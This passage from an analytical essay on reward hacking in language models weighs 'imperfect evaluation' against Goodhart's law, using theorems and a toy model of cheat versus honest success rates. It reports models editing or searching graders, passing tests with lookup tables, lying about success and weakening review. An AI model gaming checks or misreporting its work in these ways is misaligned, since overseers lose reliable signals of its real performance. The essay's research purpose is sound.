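The gap between approval and truth cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. When the model answered without reasoning and was right 21% of the time, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 73.5. On a related set of problems, where it could reason and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 8.6. Yet the judge could solve 93% of the original problems itself, so it was capable of checking them.

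Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on problems that the model could rarely solve. On such problems, a successful cheat receives a larger advantage, as in the median example. The tasks Greenblatt describes were usually hard both to do and to check, and personal experience cannot separate the effects of the two.

Greenblatt acknowledges other weaknesses in this evidence. It comes mostly from one person's use of two models, deliberately pushing them to their limits, supplemented by other people's impressions. Some of the failures may have been due to a lack of skill. Greenblatt was also unsure how much of the problem would remain if the grading were perfect, and thought it about 70% likely that this exact behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. Both models now have successors.

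Some broader evidence suggests that the behaviour is not limited to Greenblatt's projects. Rogero reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined transcripts of people's real work with coding agents and found high rates of lying about success and of weakening monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. Rogero's summary does not compare easily checked tasks with others, so it supports Greenblatt's description of the behaviour more than the proposed cause.

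The difficulty of checking work also explains deception better than it explains sycophancy. It can explain why a rater accepts a confident answer to an obscure question, or why people in the study by Sharma and colleagues preferred the truth less reliably as misconceptions got harder. But a rater may prefer a compliment while knowing that it is exaggerated. Making the work easier to check would not change that preference, which plays no part in a unit test.

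## Whether "imperfect evaluation" explains more than Goodhart's law

A rater who likes compliments and a test suite with three fixed inputs have little in common except that both let a model earn reward for bad work. The imperfect-evaluation explanation treats that similarity as the root of the trouble. A sceptic can reply that this explains little, because every evaluator is imperfect, as the Qwen team concedes when it calls every verifier a proxy. A factor present in every case cannot explain why the cases differ, just as the presence of oxygen cannot explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't.

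The cases differ a great deal. Gray Swan's worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as its best. With a lax checker, a model learned to repeat the labels in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, while Zhang's weak tests barely changed what the models learned. "The evaluator was imperfect" fits all these results equally well, so on its own it seems to add nothing to Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

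In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reprints this original wording. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

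Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. If a score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be lucky as well as good. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better than average. No inexact measure can avoid this, but choosing by score still picks better answers than choosing at random.

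In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. An example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The LLM judge that approved an agent's endless nested "if" conditions probably failed in the same way. Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a measure breaks its connection to the goal, as when a teacher raises the grades in the register and the pupils learn nothing.

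Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An agent that replaces its own scoring function is also an example, although it uses the same method as the teacher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out because the models of the time were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. Less than three years later, o3 searched a running grader for the answer.

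The variants are useful because they call for different responses. Averaging more ratings reduces random error but doesn't stop an agent from editing the grading code. The variants also strengthen the sceptic's case, since a law that covers chance errors, faulty measures and deliberate exploitation of incentives can accommodate almost anything. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes this complaint about the list itself, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that any definition that includes the regressional kind must be very wide.

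### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the sceptic a theorem. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. For a language model answering one question, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The expected return $J$ of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the proxy's expected return while lowering the true one:

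$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

They illustrate this with a house-cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a set of cleaned rooms that scores higher than another is never worse for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

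The theorem applies to sets of policies that contain some policy along with every small variation of it. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones. The result still holds when considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because those sets also contain small variations.

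Finite sets of policies are the exception. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always some proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward and still cannot be hacked. The median example shows how fragile this is:

| Policy | Expected score on the three tests | Share of correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct function | 1 | 100% |
| Always the lookup table | 1 | 0% |
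| Always the mean | 0 | 0% |
| Correct function half the time, mean otherwise | 0.5 | 50% |

With only the first three policies available, the three tests are unhackable. The lookup table only ties with the correct function. Adding the fourth policy makes the tests hackable, because switching from that policy to the lookup table raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the share of correct functions from 50% to 0%. A language model can mix its answers in any proportion, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

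Expanding the suite from three tests to 3,000 still leaves it hackable if a single wrong program can pass. Careful raters, careless raters and LLM judges also count as hackable. Because nearly every evaluator is hackable in this sense, a developer can't use hackability to predict which ones will lead a model to cheat.

But hackability is a very weak condition. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts every reversal, including ones that would never occur in training. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. All nine rewards were probably hackable in the formal sense, so something else must explain why only five led to hacking. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each reversal by how likely it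 is to occur in training.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than a reference policy would have earned. In one of its examples, a traffic-control system is reward hacking because total commuting time is longer than with ordinary human driving. By this standard, ten updates on the median task would not count as reward hacking, because the share of correct functions rises from 25% to about 65%, even though about a third of the answers end up as lookup tables. A run that ended with only lookup tables would count. The definition therefore separates these cases, but it cannot predict which outcome a run will have.

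### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The dispute between the two explanations is partly about how specific a cause should be. *Proportionality* (Woodward, 2021) retells the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. When shown a scarlet target, she pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at crimson too. Saying that she pecked because the target had some colour or other is too general and false, because she would not have pecked at a blue one.

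Blaming human judgement in particular seems too narrow, because a model can still learn to cheat when an automated checker replaces the human rater. This objection seems right for reward hacking. It is less clear for sycophancy, which arises only if the evaluator scores agreement above truth. Many people do this and unit tests can't, so "human" is a rough but useful label for the evaluators that matter in that case.

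A narrow cause can still be a real cause. Woodward agrees with an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it would be odd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect. Similarly, raters' errors may have caused the convincing wrong answers in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, even if an LLM judge's errors could have produced similar ones. Woodward therefore treats the fit between cause and effect as a matter of degree.

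The wider explanation may instead be too general, closer to "some colour or other" than to "red", because Zhang's tests were certainly imperfect and the models did not learn to exploit them. Woodward's approach suggests that a better explanation would describe how the effect responds when someone changes the cause, without claiming responses that don't occur or omitting ones that do. "The evaluator was imperfect" describes only one change, switching to a perfect evaluator, and developers rarely have one.

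### Unification that comes too easily

Bringing flattery and lookup tables under one heading can still look like progress. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed the view that explaining is a kind of unifying, in which science derives many facts from a few patterns of argument. But a pattern may cover many facts only because it would cover anything. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, describes Kitcher's test for this. If relaxing the instructions about what may fill the pattern's blanks would let it yield any sentence at all, the unification is spurious, and the words around the blanks are, as Kitcher put it, "idling".

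The wider explanation follows a pattern: the model did ___ because an imperfect evaluator rewarded ___. Compliments, lookup tables and goblins all fit the blanks, but so would behaviour nobody has ever seen, such as answering every question in rhyme. Strictly speaking, the pattern passes Kitcher's test, since it produces only sentences about what a model did. Gijsbers shows that this loophole is general. "It is bigger than the moon, therefore it is bigger than the moon" explains nothing, but it also passes because it cannot produce sentences about anything else.

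Gijsbers also argues that the test rejects good explanations. For example, someone asks why a rose is red and learns that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. The logical form of that answer alone could yield any conclusion, but the answer is informative because its premises are informative, and the questioner could have checked them without looking at the rose.

The imperfect-evaluation explanation likewise gains content when someone can establish the flaw independently of the cheating. Lyu and colleagues did this by calculating each trick's exposure and using it to predict which one a model would exploit first. Inferring a new flaw from each new cheat adds much less content. Gijsbers describes a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert in which a hypothesis invented to explain one observation makes knowledge less unified, because it adds more that needs explaining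 than it explains.

Even without such details, the general claim has some content, because it implies that a model trained only on correctly judged work won't learn to cheat. The experiment with honest coding answers is evidence against that. The claim becomes empty if its defenders respond to every such result by finding some way in which the evaluator was imperfect.

### When a cheat pays better than honest work

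A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what sort of detail would help. Suppose that on some kind of task a language model either makes an honest attempt or uses a hack. The honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability $q$ and the hack earns it with probability $f$. Anything else earns 0. If a share $h$ of all attempts are hacks, the average score is $hf + (1-h)q$, and the average advantage of a hack is

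$$A_{\text{hack}} = f - \left[hf + (1-h)q\right] = (1-h)(f-q)$$

This is positive exactly when $f$ is greater than $q$, so training favours the hack whenever it succeeds more often than honest work. Let the evaluator accept the hack 60% of the time, let 10% of attempts be hacks at the start, and use the same simplified update as in the median example, with a step size of 0.4. An easy task and a hard one then turn out very differently:

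| | Easy task, $q$ = 0.9 | Hard task, $q$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Advantage of the hack | −0.27 | +0.36 |
| Advantage of honest work | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Hacks after one update | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| Hacks after ten updates | 3.0% | 33.9% |

The evaluator rewards the hack at the same rate in both columns, more than half the time. Training nearly eliminates the hack on the easy task but teaches the model to cheat on the hard one. The result depends on how the evaluator's error rate compares with the model's chance of succeeding honestly, which the word "imperfect" does not capture.

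Several results fit the prediction that harder tasks lead to more cheating. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on problems that the model could rarely solve. Helff and colleagues gave models puzzles about trains at 20 levels of complexity, and counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Agents in *Coding or Cheating?* usually began to search for the published fix when they got stuck. The last two studies observed models after training, so they show which tasks the models cheat on, but the models may have learned to cheat on different ones.

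One result that seems to contradict the prediction is probably consistent with it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared eight settings, including easy and hard programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result. The three settings where models cheated most on average included the easy problems but not the hard ones. Honest work could never pass the incorrect test, so $q$ was zero for both. To cheat successfully, a model had to write a program that passed all the correct tests and then special-case the wrong one. This is simpler when the problem is easy, so $f$ was probably higher for the easy problems.

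If so, $f$ depends on how skilled the model is at carrying out the hack as well as how likely the evaluator is to accept it, and models should cheat more as honest work gets harder relative to cheating. This interpretation was made afterwards to fit the result, and the study measured neither probability.

The illustration also holds $q$ fixed, whereas real models improve with practice. If honest attempts on the hard task reached a 70% success rate before the hack became dominant, training would start to favour honest attempts again. A hack that spreads quickly prevents this by leaving the model with fewer honest attempts to learn from. The illustration also covers only behaviour that training rewards directly, so it doesn't explain why cheating on coding tests generalises to blackmail.

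### What sets the odds for the cheat

For a test suite, $f$ depends mainly on coverage and access. The lookup table passes three visible tests every time but would almost never pass three new ones. Access can matter as much as the tests. When Zeng and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to cheat, it succeeded on 69.9% of tasks if it had to guess what the original checker tested for and on 99.3% if it could read the checker's code.

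When a person is the evaluator, $f$ depends on how persuasive the answer is and how much the person understands. A programmer who opens the file will almost never accept the three-line lookup table. But the reading experiment showed that training can make a model better at arguing for wrong answers, so $f$ can rise even if the evaluators don't change.

LLM judges can share some human weaknesses and add others, such as approving a lone brace. What a judge looks at may matter more than what kind of judge it is. *The Verification Horizon* describes unit tests as cheap and fairly hard to game, but says they cover little of what users want. It describes LLM judges as better at capturing that intent but easier for an improving model to exploit. For web pages, the Qwen team found that an LLM judge that only read the source code could be exploited through sheer length. Another LLM judge resisted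 this because it opened the page in a browser and used it like a visitor, so it could see whether the page worked.

Greenblatt suspects that models mislead most where work is hard to check, which is also a claim about $f$. It would apply to both a rushed person and an LLM judge without an answer key, because both would have trouble checking the work.

These details meet Woodward's standard better than either general claim because each identifies a specific thing to change and a specific effect to look for. Adding fresh inputs should reduce the use of lookup tables but not flattery. Giving raters more time should reduce invented evidence in RLHF but have no effect on a run scored only by a test suite. Human involvement matters only through its effect on $f$ for a particular cheat.

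### When the errors in a score are extreme

A pass-or-fail test scores a program 0 or 1, so it can overrate a bad program by at most 1. Other scores have no upper limit, so the size of an evaluator's rare mistakes matters as well as their number. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* doubts that small errors are as harmless as the other believes. This participant recalls setting a daily reading target in pages at age 20 and drifting towards light books, which looked like harm from an ordinary, imprecise measure.

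Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors ruin the outcome. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is the evaluator's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. It is light-tailed if that chance falls faster, as it does on a bell curve.

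Developers who use RLHF commonly penalise a model for moving far from where it started. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of each output before ($Q$) and after ($P$):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed error. A model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than before. It does so by producing a few outputs with enormous errors slightly more often.

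The exploit that made KernelBench report a 93,862-fold speedup shows how this could work. Suppose a model's legitimate routines run twice as fast as the reference, and its use of the exploit rises from one attempt in a million to one in 10,000. The average reported speedup then rises from about 2.1 to 11.4, although the KL divergence between the old and new behaviour is less than 0.0004 and practically none of the routines are any faster.

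If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true value, true value instead rises without limit as the developers relax the penalty (assuming that it has no upper limit). A model can therefore keep improving even if its evaluator is wrong about every answer.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger reward model would overrate. A chat model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from its starting point by more than 13 units and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. So heavy tails were probably not a problem for these two reward models, though both were small and the search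 covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

Light-tailed errors can still mislead selection if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but occur only when the true value is middling. Selecting for high scores then favours middling work whose errors raise its score over excellent work. The researchers suspect that such a dependence explains why true performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

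Mathematicians have since separated harmless cases from harmful ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that bell-curve errors produce only a weak form of the law. Errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's can produce a strong form, in which a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the top scores. Both they and Kwa and colleagues assumed for these comparisons that error and goal were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, and both follow bell curves with $a$ greater than $b$, then selecting for scores above a high threshold $m$ gives an average true value of about

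$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, two thirds of any increase in the threshold reflects improvement in the goal. The correlation between score and goal among the selected cases still shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, because the goal keeps improving even as the measure stops being informative.

They also constructed a case in which the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low true value. Selecting for high scores then drives true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, true value falls faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how error and true value are related, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

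None of this applies directly to pass-or-fail tests. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, and no lookup table can score more than 1 on such a test. A lookup table can still displace honest work if it succeeds more often. Capping other scores also has a drawback. If developers capped the rewards of a stock-trading agent, for example, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

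### Three claims and their predictions

The details of an evaluator turn a general complaint into something a developer could use or refute:

| | Human judgement is the root | Imperfect evaluation is the root | Imperfect evaluation, with details of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the failure | Bad work that people like or fail to notice | Whatever some evaluator happens to reward | Cheats that the model already tries and that succeed more often than honest work |
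| Growth with capability | Worse as AI work outgrows human understanding | No definite prediction | Less cheating where honest success catches up with $f$, more where models find better cheats or face harder tasks |
| Remedy | Better-informed judges, or no human judges | A better evaluator of some kind | Close particular loopholes, make honest success more likely, or limit extreme scores |

The evidence on the form of the failure favours the third column. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training always included automatically checked mathematics and code. Exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. People's weaknesses don't obviously explain this difference, but it would make sense if the models learned what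 their checkers let through. The paper also considers the possibility that harmless reasoning in training generalised into cheating, which its data cannot rule out.

Greater capability seems to reduce reward hacking in some cases and increase it in others. Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, as one would expect if they could do more of the work honestly. But when Helff and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to medium, then high, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. Across the wider range of settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, more reasoning increased cheating only slightly, and it reduced cheating in at least one setting for every model. The third column is compatible with all these results, but it didn't predict them. A proper prediction would require measuring $q$ and $f$ before training.

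The Qwen team draws a stronger conclusion, that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve and that verifiers must therefore evolve alongside them. Imperfect evaluation alone doesn't imply this. On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable model may solve tasks legitimately so often that the old cheats no longer give it an advantage. The conclusion holds if developers keep moving to tasks that models can barely do, or if stronger models keep finding cheats that work better, and both seem likely in practice.

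The two explanations differ most in the remedies they suggest. The comparison of $q$ with $f$ implies that easier tasks would reduce cheating even with the same test suite, while blaming human judgement gives no reason to expect this. A developer could start with problems that the model can often solve and make them harder only as it improves. Partial credit for honest but incomplete work should help for the same reason, as should some reward for admitting failure. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, letting models give up substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. However, those models had finished training and received no reward either way.

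Skalse and colleagues expect nearly every learned reward to be hackable, so they recommend limiting how far training optimises a reward or which policies it can reach. The easy task in the illustration suggests that these limits are sometimes unnecessary, because further training on it makes the hack rarer. On the hard task, stopping early would reduce hacking but leave a model that still fails most of the time. Someone could test the idea by training one model on easy problems and an identical one on hard problems, with the same loophole in both test suites. If the hack spread equally fast in both, then comparing $q$ with $f$ would be the wrong way to fill in the details.
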